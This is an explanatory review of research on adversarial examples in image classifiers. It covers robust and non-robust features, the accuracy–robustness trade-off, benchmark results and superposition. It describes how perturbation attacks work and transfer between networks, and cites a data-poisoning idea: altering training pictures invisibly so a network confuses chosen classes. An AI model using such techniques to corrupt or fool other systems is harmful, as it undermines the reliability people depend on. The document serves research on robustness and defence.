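The permuted version is the more striking of the two because a network that learned from visible shapes would learn that deer are "dogs" and get ordinary deer wrong. A network that labels ordinary deer correctly after this training must have learned from the alterations, which contained something that ordinary deer also have.

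Ilyas and colleagues also trained networks of five designs on pictures of this kind. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. We would expect this if attacks carry over between networks because the networks use similar features.

They also conclude that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answer can both make sense to people and be faithful to the network. For example, an explanation that points only to a dog's ears would leave out part of what determined the answer.

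### Did visible features leak into the alterations?

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to test these results. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that two of these researchers, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the experiment with relabelled pictures.

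Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the alterations might contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose that ear shape is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can change it by 0.1. If the target labels are chosen at random, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats with ears at 1.1 and half are dogs with ears at −0.9. The average is 0.1, so ear shape weakly predicts the correct label. If every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the pictures labelled "cat" all have ears at −0.9, and the normal relationship between ear shape and label is reversed.

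To measure this, Goh trained a linear classifier on the relabelled pictures using only ten simple robust features. It got 23.5% of ordinary test pictures right when trained with random targets and 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, when trained with permuted targets. Leakage therefore explains a good part of the 63.3%, perhaps more than Goh measured, since more complex robust features could leak too. He found no sign that it explains the 43.7%.

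The network in the permuted version learns from visible shapes as well as from the alterations, and the balance depends on the attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, counted how often such a network gave the correct label and how often it gave the label that visible shapes would suggest. With an ℓ₂ limit, it gave the correct label for 33.2% of pictures and the shape-based label for 27.3%. With an ℓ∞ limit, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%.

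Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary images even when every training image is mislabelled and none has been altered. He regards the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as a special case of learning from another model's errors. The original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that if a model associates green backgrounds with frogs, it may label a horse on grass as a frog, and a second model can learn the association from that mistake. They take this as support for their view, because the second model learns features that the first one used. But anyone can see a green background, so learning from wrong labels shows only that a pattern is useful. The small size of the alterations in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues suggests that people can't see the patterns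 involved.

Nakkiran also warned that somebody who could alter every training picture slightly, without changing the labels, could make the trained network confuse the classes in a chosen way. Using the original figures, he calculated that such a network would give the neighbouring class for 43.7% of ordinary pictures, calling cats birds, for instance. A person who checked the training set by eye would find nothing wrong.

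### Attacks that use no features

If every adversarial example worked by changing useful features, a network could become robust only by giving those features up. Nakkiran showed that some work differently. He trained ten more networks for the same task and looked for alterations that fooled the network under attack while the other ten still gave the right answer. In place of the usual loss, he minimized

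L(f(x′), t) + average of L(fᵢ(x′), y)

where f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks. With an ℓ∞ limit, these alterations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary attacks carried over 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his own alterations, the new network gave the correct label for only 2.5% of ordinary pictures. It followed the visible shapes instead. The alterations had exploited accidents of one network and contained nothing that another could learn.

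He also built a task in which such accidents arise even though the data contain no fragile features. The pictures are all black or all white, apart from slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a large network trained until it fitted even the wrong labels misclassified pictures after changes of 0.01. Stopping training early prevented this overfitting and made the network robust.

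Nakkiran also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is uninformative, because every dataset has some. For any robust feature, one can define a second that agrees with it on all real pictures but reverses on the slightly altered pictures that an attacker could reach. The second feature is useful and non-robust by definition, but it tells us nothing about the data. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree that a more precise theory would be valuable, but they argue that their experiments show more than the definition does. They also say they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing the accidental ones won't remove the whole problem.

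Crawford and colleagues measured how common each kind is. They trained four copies of a network from different starting weights and measured how much the copies' combined answer for a picture changed after an attack on the original network. They divided this change by the usual difference between the answers for ordinary pictures of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies treat the altered picture as a different object, so the attack has probably changed features that all of them use. A score near 0 means the attack exploits a weakness that only the original network has.

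When attacks changed each pixel value by at most 1/255, 64.3% of the successful ones scored below 0.10. That share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Very small attacks therefore mostly exploit blind spots, while larger ones mostly change shared features.

The two kinds also respond to different remedies. A training method called sharpness-aware minimization, which favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss, reduced the share of blind spots at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But it didn't make shared features any harder for attacks to change. The average alteration needed was 0.013 per pixel value with or without the method, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. Better methods therefore seem able to remove blind spots without giving up useful features.

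### How hidden are the patterns?

Some fragile features may be fragments of things that people see perfectly well. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that a network may respond to a small part of a larger pattern, such as a cat's whiskers, which looks meaningless on its own. To test this, they trained networks on relabelled pictures with permuted targets, so that only non-robust features could help, and tested them on robustified pictures, in which only robust features should be informative. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks should have done no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10 they got between 11.1% and 14.3% right, against 10% for guessing. That supports the idea, though only weakly, and the imperfect filter makes it harder to interpret. (Superposition, in which features overlap inside a network, is another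 possible source of fragility.)

People may also notice more than they realise. Buckner describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered images misled people who saw them only briefly. In another, Zhou and Firestone showed people images that had fooled networks and asked them to guess which labels the networks had given. People did better than chance for most of the images, though many looked like nonsense. The patterns in this second experiment were visible, so it provides little evidence about alterations as faint as the panda's.

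Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the fragile features should be called useful. Ilyas and colleagues had tested them only in supervised learning, where a network trains on labelled pictures. Li and colleagues added three methods that learn from pictures without labels: matching different versions of the same picture, filling in missing patches, and removing added noise. They trained networks by each method on robustified pictures and on pictures like those in the control above, which carry an ordinary network's features. Then they fitted a simple classifier to what each network had learned.

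Li and colleagues compared the accuracy that each learning method achieved with robustified and non-robust pictures to what it achieved with natural CIFAR-10 pictures. Even with the least favourable method, robustified pictures gave 0.791 of the accuracy from natural ones, but non-robust pictures gave only 0.307. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks that had learned by different methods, even when their designs were the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

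This is good evidence that the features are less general than visible ones. It doesn't show that they are unreal, because a faint texture might distinguish cats from dogs but help little in filling in a missing patch. In their paper, "truly useful" means useful for every method they tried, which is a demanding standard for a feature used only to predict a label.

### Real properties or artefacts?

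Buckner connects this dispute with an old problem in philosophy. Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to mean green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", so we can't decide from the observations alone which one to project into the future. W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice properties that helped their ancestors predict things. Buckner points out that this gives us some reason to trust the features we notice, but no reason to think the others are useless, since evolution did not prepare us for tasks such as predicting how proteins fold.

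He therefore warns against sorting patterns into only signal and noise. A pattern can also be an artefact, introduced by the method of processing, and still help with prediction. Lens flare in a photograph is a good guide to where the light is, but it isn't an object in the scene, and its shape depends partly on the lens. Another example is the Gibbs phenomenon, in which a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a signal with a sudden jump overshoots near the jump. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong height for the signal.

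A pattern that people can't see may still be real rather than an artefact. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to us. Those contrasts may explain why some birds attract a mate and others don't.

If non-robust features are real in this sense, removing them discards information, and people may have to rely on predictions that they cannot check by looking. In Buckner's example, AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins at its first competition. Buckner speculates that its success may depend on patterns spread along the whole protein that are too complicated for any scientist to grasp. A science that relied on such patterns might make very good predictions while explaining little of what it predicts.

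If the features are artefacts, they may predict well only while the conditions that produce them stay the same. A new network design could then change what the features mean. But engineers may be able to find and correct the cause. They traced the chequerboard patterns in the output of early image generators to the way those networks assembled a picture from overlapping patches, and corrected the problem.

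Buckner proposes several ways to tell which features are artefacts. One is to study which designs and settings produce which features. Another is triangulation, which means applying very different methods to the same data and placing more trust in the features that recur. The evidence so far is mixed. Networks of several designs share non-robust features, but networks that learn without labels use them much less. The agreement among Crawford and colleagues' four copies is weak evidence here, because copies of one design would also share its artefacts.

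A third test is intervention, or whether scientists can use a pattern to change what it predicts. Buckner used to get a migraine aura, a jagged shape in his field of vision, whenever he cycled through a certain German forest in the sun. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but treating it with medicine would not have changed the forest. If scientists could use a network's hidden pattern to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is more than an artefact.

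Even a real pattern may not deserve much trust. The metal token in Zech and colleagues' X-rays was a real object that anyone could see, and networks of many designs would probably have learned to use it, so it would have passed the test of triangulation. But moving the token would not have changed anyone's lungs, and relying on it did not help the network with patients in Indiana.

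## How much accuracy does robustness cost?

If networks owe part of their accuracy to features that a tiny alteration can reverse, training them to ignore those features should make them less accurate. It usually does, and in the experiments by Ilyas and colleagues the loss was about 4 percentage points. Among ordinarily trained networks, the more accurate ones also tend to be easier to fool. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and fitted a curve relating accuracy to the size of the alteration needed to fool a network. On that curve, the alteration needed for a network with 80% accuracy is about half as large as for one with 70%.

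Neither result shows that the loss is unavoidable.

### A task in which robustness must cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task and proved that no method avoids the loss of accuracy on it. Each example has one strong feature, d weak features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature varies independently around an average of ηy, with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

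Let p be 0.95, d be 10,000 and η be 0.03. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and one that uses a single weak feature is right about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06. This hardly affects the strong feature, which would have to move by 1 to reach zero. But the attacker can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite class. A classifier that relies on their average is then right only 0.13% of the time.

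The theorem covers every possible classifier. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then for any ε of at least 2η,

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary examples can be right on at most 19% under attack, and one that is right on 96% can be right on at most 76%. For a classifier that is right on 95%, the limit under attack is also 95%, which it can reach by using only the strong feature.

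The multiplier comes from cases in which the strong feature points to one class and the weak features to the other. This happens about 5% of the time in ordinary data, when the strong feature is wrong, and about 95% of the time under attack, when the strong feature is right. The classifier receives the same kind of input in both situations, so it has to treat them the same way. If it follows the strong feature in a share s of these cases, it gets 0.05s of the ordinary examples wrong and 0.95s of the attacked ones right. Each percentage point of accuracy lost therefore adds at most 19 points of robustness.

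More data would not help, because the bound applies even to a classifier built with full knowledge of the task. The training method still affects how the classifier trades accuracy against robustness. For slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a linear classifier gets over 99% accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy with ordinary training, and 95% on both with adversarial training.

Some of the paper's experiments on real pictures fit this task, though real pictures may not resemble it. Adversarial training sometimes made networks more accurate when there were few training pictures, particularly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It made them less accurate with the full data sets, as we would expect if faint features take a lot of data to learn. The robust networks were also easier to interpret, because the features they learned agreed better with what people see in the pictures.

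### Two kinds of error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of ordinary examples that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error is the share of examples that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, so an attacker can change the answer by pushing them across.

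In their example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into stripes of width ε whose labels alternate between positive and negative. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has a natural error of 0, but every number is within ε of a neighboring stripe, so its boundary error is 1. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is useless, with a natural error of ½, but it has no boundary error, so its robust error is lower than the first classifier's.

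Their training method, TRADES, reduces both parts together. Let f(x) be a score whose sign gives the answer, and let φ be a loss that is high when its argument is negative. TRADES looks for the f that minimizes

E[ φ(f(x)y) + max over x′ of φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ) ]

where x′ ranges over the permitted alterations of x. The first term is low when the answer is correct. The second is low when the altered input gets the same answer as the original, whether or not that answer is correct. The number λ sets the balance. As λ grows, the second term matters less, and in the striped example training approaches the classifier that knows every stripe. As λ shrinks towards zero, training approaches the one that always answers "positive". Later versions multiply the second term by a number β instead, so a higher β puts more weight on robustness.

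In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained networks with three values of β. In the table, the number before each slash is the network's percentage accuracy on ordinary test pictures, and the number after it is its percentage accuracy under attack. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 for MNIST, 0.031 (about 8/255) for CIFAR-10 and 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet.

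| Training | MNIST, small network | MNIST, large network | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.20 / 59.83 | 99.51 / 86.01 | 93.81 / 0.00 | 93.47 / 7.89 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 99.26 / 96.60 | 99.58 / 98.10 | 84.96 / 43.66 | 92.27 / 79.90 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 98.96 / 96.66 | 99.57 / 98.54 | 85.55 / 46.63 | 90.75 / 82.28 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 97.54 / 93.68 | 99.59 / 98.73 | 84.46 / 48.58 | 88.92 / 82.13 |

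The loss of accuracy varies a lot. On MNIST, the large network became much more robust and lost no accuracy, while the small one lost 1.7 points at the highest β, so some of the loss can come from using too small a network. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 1 to 3 lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points and raised robustness by 2.4, which is the trade-off the method is designed to make. On CIFAR-10, the same change improved both accuracy and robustness, so the network with β = 1 was not on the Pareto frontier. Nearly all of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 came from using TRADES at all, rather than from the choice of β.

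### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues argue that robustness need not reduce accuracy on real pictures. They call a task r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, measured by the largest difference in any one pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes are 0.212 apart. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.031 could make two pictures identical only if they were within 0.062 of each other. Classes in MNIST, Restricted ImageNet and a set of photographed house numbers were also far enough apart to prevent this, after the researchers removed a few duplicates and very noisy pictures.

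Every r-separated task provably has a classifier that is always right, even when an attacker alters the input by less than r. The classifier measures how far the input is from the nearest possible member of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cats and at least 2r from everything else. After an alteration smaller than r, it is less than r from the cats and more than r from the other classes, so the answer is still "cat".

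The proof doesn't show how to find this classifier, which depends on every possible picture of a cat, not just those in the training set. A new picture of a cat may be closer to a dog in the training set than to any of the cats.

Yang and colleagues therefore examined what goes wrong in training. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of the training pictures correctly, and about 93% under attack. On test pictures, it managed only 83.51% and 43.51%, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new pictures. They then added dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random parts of the network during training. On the house numbers, this raised the accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% on ordinary pictures and from 54.37% to 62.41% under attack. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller.

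Extra data is another remedy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained network labels additional pictures and a second network trains for robustness on both these and the original pictures. Yang and colleagues tested a version without the additional pictures, and it did not close the gap.

### How both theorems can be true

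The two theorems make incompatible assumptions, so they cannot contradict each other. Tsipras and colleagues assume that the classes overlap. In their setup, the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the weak ones follow bell curves, which never reach zero, so any input could belong to either class, even if one is far more likely. Yang and colleagues assume that the classes never come within 2r of each other. The two groups disagree about which assumption is realistic for photographs.

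The measured distances do not settle this, because sampled examples can be far apart even when the classes overlap. Suppose we draw 50,000 examples from the task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, using the numbers above. Any two examples from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 weak features, over 30 times the 0.12 needed to pass the separation test. Yet no classifier for this task can be right on 99% of ordinary examples and also on more than 19% of attacked ones.

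Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured actual pictures, not the whole distribution the pictures come from. Their measurements rule out one simple explanation for the loss of accuracy, that the benchmarks contain many near-identical pictures with different labels. The extent to which better methods have reduced the loss is more useful evidence of whether the remainder is inherent.

### What the benchmarks show

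In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues rank published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The most recent entries in their tables are from 2024. In the selection below, the figure for adversarial training in 2018 comes from an earlier edition of the list, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. The attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

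| Data | Training | Network design | Ordinary pictures (%) | Under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | Extra unlabelled pictures, 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Generated pictures, 2023 | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
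| CIFAR-10 | Generated pictures, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | ResNet-50 | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, 2020 | ResNet-50 | 64.02 | 34.96 |
| ImageNet | Best under attack | Swin-L | 78.62 | 59.68 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap in accuracy on clean images between robust networks and the ordinary network in the table shrank from about 10 points with TRADES to 1.1 in 2024, while accuracy under attack rose by more than 20 points. Among the robust networks in the table with the same design as the ordinary one, the smallest gap is 2.3 points. This progress supports Yang and colleagues' view, since most of the early loss evidently came from methods and data.

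This comparison understates how much accuracy the robust networks lose, though, because they trained on millions of generated pictures and the ordinary one did not. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best ordinary classifiers are right on nearly 100% of CIFAR-10 pictures. The best robust network is still about 6 points less accurate.

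On ImageNet, a robust network and an ordinary one of the same design differ in accuracy by 12.5 points. The best robust network is more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50, but it has a larger and newer design, so making it robust may still have reduced its accuracy.

Designers can also combine an accurate network with a robust one. One such pair reached 95.19% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 69.71% under attack. That is 1.5 points higher on ordinary pictures than the most robust network but 4 points lower under attack, so designers still have to choose between accuracy and robustness.

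Whether a robust network is the better choice depends on how often attacks happen. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will mostly see ordinary street signs, so its designers may prefer the more accurate network. Using the figures in the table, the 2019 TRADES network has a higher overall accuracy than the ordinary one only if attackers alter more than about 16% of the inputs. For the 2024 network, the threshold is about 1.5%, or about 8% if the alternative is an ordinary classifier with nearly perfect accuracy. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't.

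Some proposed defences fail almost completely against strong attacks. In the earlier edition of the list, four of them scored below 2% under AutoAttack.

A network can gain other kinds of robustness without losing accuracy. Croce and colleagues also list results for common corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.72% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and 39.48% of corrupted ones. The same design, trained with altered and noisy pictures, scored 76.90% and 53.28%. Nobody chooses these corruptions to fool a particular network, so the score measures average rather than worst-case performance, and the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply.

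Robustness to attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to corruptions either. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network got 74.4% right and three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. But adversarial training does help on average across all the types of corruption.

### Scaling and the human limit

Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the 2024 network in the table, tried to predict how much further data and computing power could take robustness on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures. They then fitted a scaling law, an equation that predicts the loss, here a mixture of ordinary and adversarial loss, from the size of the network and the amount of data:

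L = E + A/Nˢ + B/Dᵗ

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, but E remains. More realistic generated pictures lower both B and E.

According to the law, when the generated pictures are good, network size (N) and the number of pictures (D) should grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times more computing power, each should be about ten times larger. Earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing power for training as the previous record-holder, but their network was less than a third of the size and about 1 percentage point more accurate under attack.

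But the law also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. The paper's best network needed a little over 10²¹, about a billionth as many. Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain, and it assumes current training methods and one family of network designs, but it suggests that more computation alone will not solve the problem.

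To find out why accuracy should level off, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network got wrong. On average they got about 64% right, about 25 percentage points less than on the same pictures before the attack. If we assume that they would get all the other attacked pictures right, their overall accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. The sample is very small, and because the attacks targeted the network, this figure doesn't measure how well people would withstand attacks aimed at them.

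The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, the attack had changed the picture so that most of the people gave it the same wrong label as the network. A classifier shouldn't have to give such a picture its original label.

These pictures also weaken the argument from class separation. The closest CIFAR-10 pictures from different classes were 0.212 apart, but changes of about 0.031 sometimes made people see a different object. A picture can therefore be much closer to the point where people see a different class than the distances between pictures in the data set suggest.

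Invalid pictures explain why the limit is below 100%, but not why networks are so far below the limit. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed these pictures, the network's accuracy under attack rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%, which still left a gap of about 17 points.

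## Does the way networks store features make them hard to interpret?

The remaining fragility may come partly from how networks store features, whichever features they use. A layer with 20 units can store 20 features, one in each unit, or it can store 100 features that overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlap could explain both why single units rarely have a clear meaning and why many tiny changes to an input can add up to a wrong answer. If so, a network could be hard to interpret even if it used only features that people would recognise.

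### Storing 100 features in 20 units

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, study superposition in a toy model, a simplified version of one that Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022. Each input x is a list of 100 features. The model compresses it into 20 numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with 20 rows and 100 columns, and Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′. Column i of W is the direction in which the model stores feature i.

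A model with two features and one hidden unit shows why sharing a unit can help. Suppose each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the other, with a strength distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The model could store the first feature exactly and always guess the average for the second, which gives an expected squared error of 0.031. Or it could store them in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first is present, at a strength of 0.8, the reconstructions are 0.8 and 0, both correct. If the strengths are 0.8 and 0.5, h is 0.3 and the reconstructions are 0.3 and 0, both wrong. But the two features occur together only 1% of the time, so the expected error is 0.0033, about a ninth of the error from storing only the first feature.

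If both features were always present, sharing would be four times worse than storing one of them (0.333 against 0.083). Superposition therefore helps when features are sparse, meaning usually absent. Many features of photographs and text are sparse, since most photographs contain no zebra and most sentences don't mention Indiana.

Larger layers give features more ways to share units. A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. We can measure the overlap between two directions of length 1 by their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

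### Why single units are hard to read

If the toy model stores all 100 features at full length, the average hidden unit has to help store at least five of them. A high value in that unit could mean that any one of those five is present, or that several are weakly present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how networks work internally, calls a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts and affects the network's behaviour on each. Such neurons are common. To find out which feature is present, one has to look at many units together and already know the direction that represents each feature.

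Superposition is useful in large networks because they can have more features to represent than dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that ResNet-18, a common image network, computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. Llama 3 8B, a language model, scores more than 128,000 possible tokens from 4,096 numbers. Because each network has more classes or tokens than numbers, their directions cannot all be perpendicular.

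Those examples concern the last step of the computation, where the features have known labels. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in the rest of a large language model as a hypothesis. They cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. In some parts of a language model, the design gives individual units no special role, so features may lie along arbitrary directions whether or not they overlap. Superposition is therefore one likely reason that neurons are hard to interpret, but probably not the only one.

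### How small overlaps add up

Let v₁, v₂, … be the directions of the features, each of length 1, and let a₁, a₂, … be their strengths. If the network reads feature j by measuring how far the layer's activity points along v_j, the result is

a_j + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · v_j), summed over every i other than j

The interference from other features is the sum of their contributions. It tends to be small on ordinary inputs, because most features are absent and the contributions of the rest partly cancel.

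Suppose that feature j has an overlap of either 0.1 or −0.1 with each of 100 other features, and that the strength of each of those features changes by 0.05. Each change moves the reading of feature j by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, up or down. If the signs are random, the total is typically about √100 × 0.005 = 0.05. If an attacker chooses the signs so that every change pushes the reading the same way, the total is 100 × 0.005 = 0.5. Changing feature j itself by 0.05 would move the reading by only 0.05, so the attacker can move it ten times as far by changing the unrelated features.

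A negative bias protects against ordinary interference but not against this attack. With a bias of −0.2, ReLU turns a random disturbance of 0.05 into zero, but the aligned disturbance still produces a reading of 0.3. The network then behaves as if feature j were present. An attacker can repeat this at each layer, because false readings in one layer become inputs to the next.

The arithmetic resembles that of the task Tsipras and colleagues constructed, in which many weak features shift together. In that task, the weak features were evidence about the answer, and a classifier had to use them to be accurate. The 100 features here, by contrast, can be irrelevant to the answer, and they affect it only because the network stores them in overlapping directions. With enough dimensions, the network could keep all its features without this interference.

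### Does superposition cause adversarial examples?

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea by changing superposition and measuring robustness, then changing robustness and measuring superposition. In the toy model, they could control superposition through the data, since sparser features lead to more overlap. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present between 10% and 100% of the time. To measure superposition, they divided the sum of the squared weights by the number of hidden units. A learned feature has a length of about 1, so this gives the number of stored features per unit, and a value above 1 means features overlap.

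They then attacked each model with changes up to 10% of the average length of an input, chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. With a second kind of attack, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. The one exception to the trend was that models became less vulnerable around the point where they stored features in opposite pairs, as in the example with one hidden unit.

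Changing how often features occur also changes the test inputs, so the comparison between models is not perfectly controlled. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have made the sparse models look more robust, which would hide the effect rather than create it.

They also ran the reverse experiment, training new models on a mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs. At the same level of sparsity, these models stored fewer features per unit than the ordinary ones. In the pair they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary model. The adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount. In a similar toy model, Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that adversarial training dropped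 exactly the 70 features out of 100 that were designed to be non-robust. This result depends heavily on the chosen amplitudes, which were 30 times smaller for those features than for the others.

The evidence from a real network concerns only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, not whether reducing superposition makes a network more robust. Gorton and Lewis tested versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. Nobody can count the features of such a network directly, so they used a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that tries to describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. They expected the description to be less accurate when more features overlap. For a given number of active features, it was more accurate for the more robust networks, which suggests that adversarial training had reduced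 superposition.

Attacked images also activated more features than ordinary ones. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under an attack with many steps, but only to 128 under an attack with one step. We would expect this if attacks work by activating many interfering features, but an image unlike anything in the training data might activate extra features for other reasons.

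Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in ResNet18 without changing anything else, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust, or measure how much of the network's vulnerability comes from it. Vulnerability has several sources. In Nakkiran's work, an overfitted network was fragile on black and white pictures even though the data contained no fragile features.

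Gorton and Lewis conclude that if superposition is a primary cause, there is an unavoidable trade-off between capacity and robustness. Overlap between features lets a network imitate a much larger one, and making it robust would require giving up some of that capacity. The trade-off is clearest for a network of fixed size. A larger network might have room to store the same features with less overlap, in which case robustness would require more computing power instead of a loss of accuracy. If this account is right, making networks more robust should also make them easier to interpret, which fits the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that people could make more sense of the features in robust networks.

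### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

In work that first appeared in October 2025, Stevinson and colleagues asked whether the overlaps can predict what an attack will look like. They built a simple task in which each input number is evidence for one class and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. The model has to compress the evidence into a layer with fewer units than there are classes. The researchers could recompute the right answer after any change, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's answer but not the right answer.

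Suppose the attacker wants to turn class j into class k. If w_j and w_k are the directions along which the model reads the two classes, and W is the table of weights that compresses the input, the most efficient change to the input is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The attacker changes each input number according to how closely its stored direction matches the direction from class j to class k. This also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with that one. Stevinson and colleagues compared this formula with attacks found by projected gradient descent. The average similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

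When the model had as many units as classes, it stored each class separately, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The only way to change its answer was to change which class had the most evidence.

The overlaps also help explain why an attack on one model can fool another. When the researchers generated each input number independently, models with different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When they put the classes in a fixed circular order and made neighbours tend to occur together, the models learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred. Ilyas and colleagues had attributed transfer to fragile features that different networks learn from the same data. In this experiment, the data affected transfer by determining which features overlapped.

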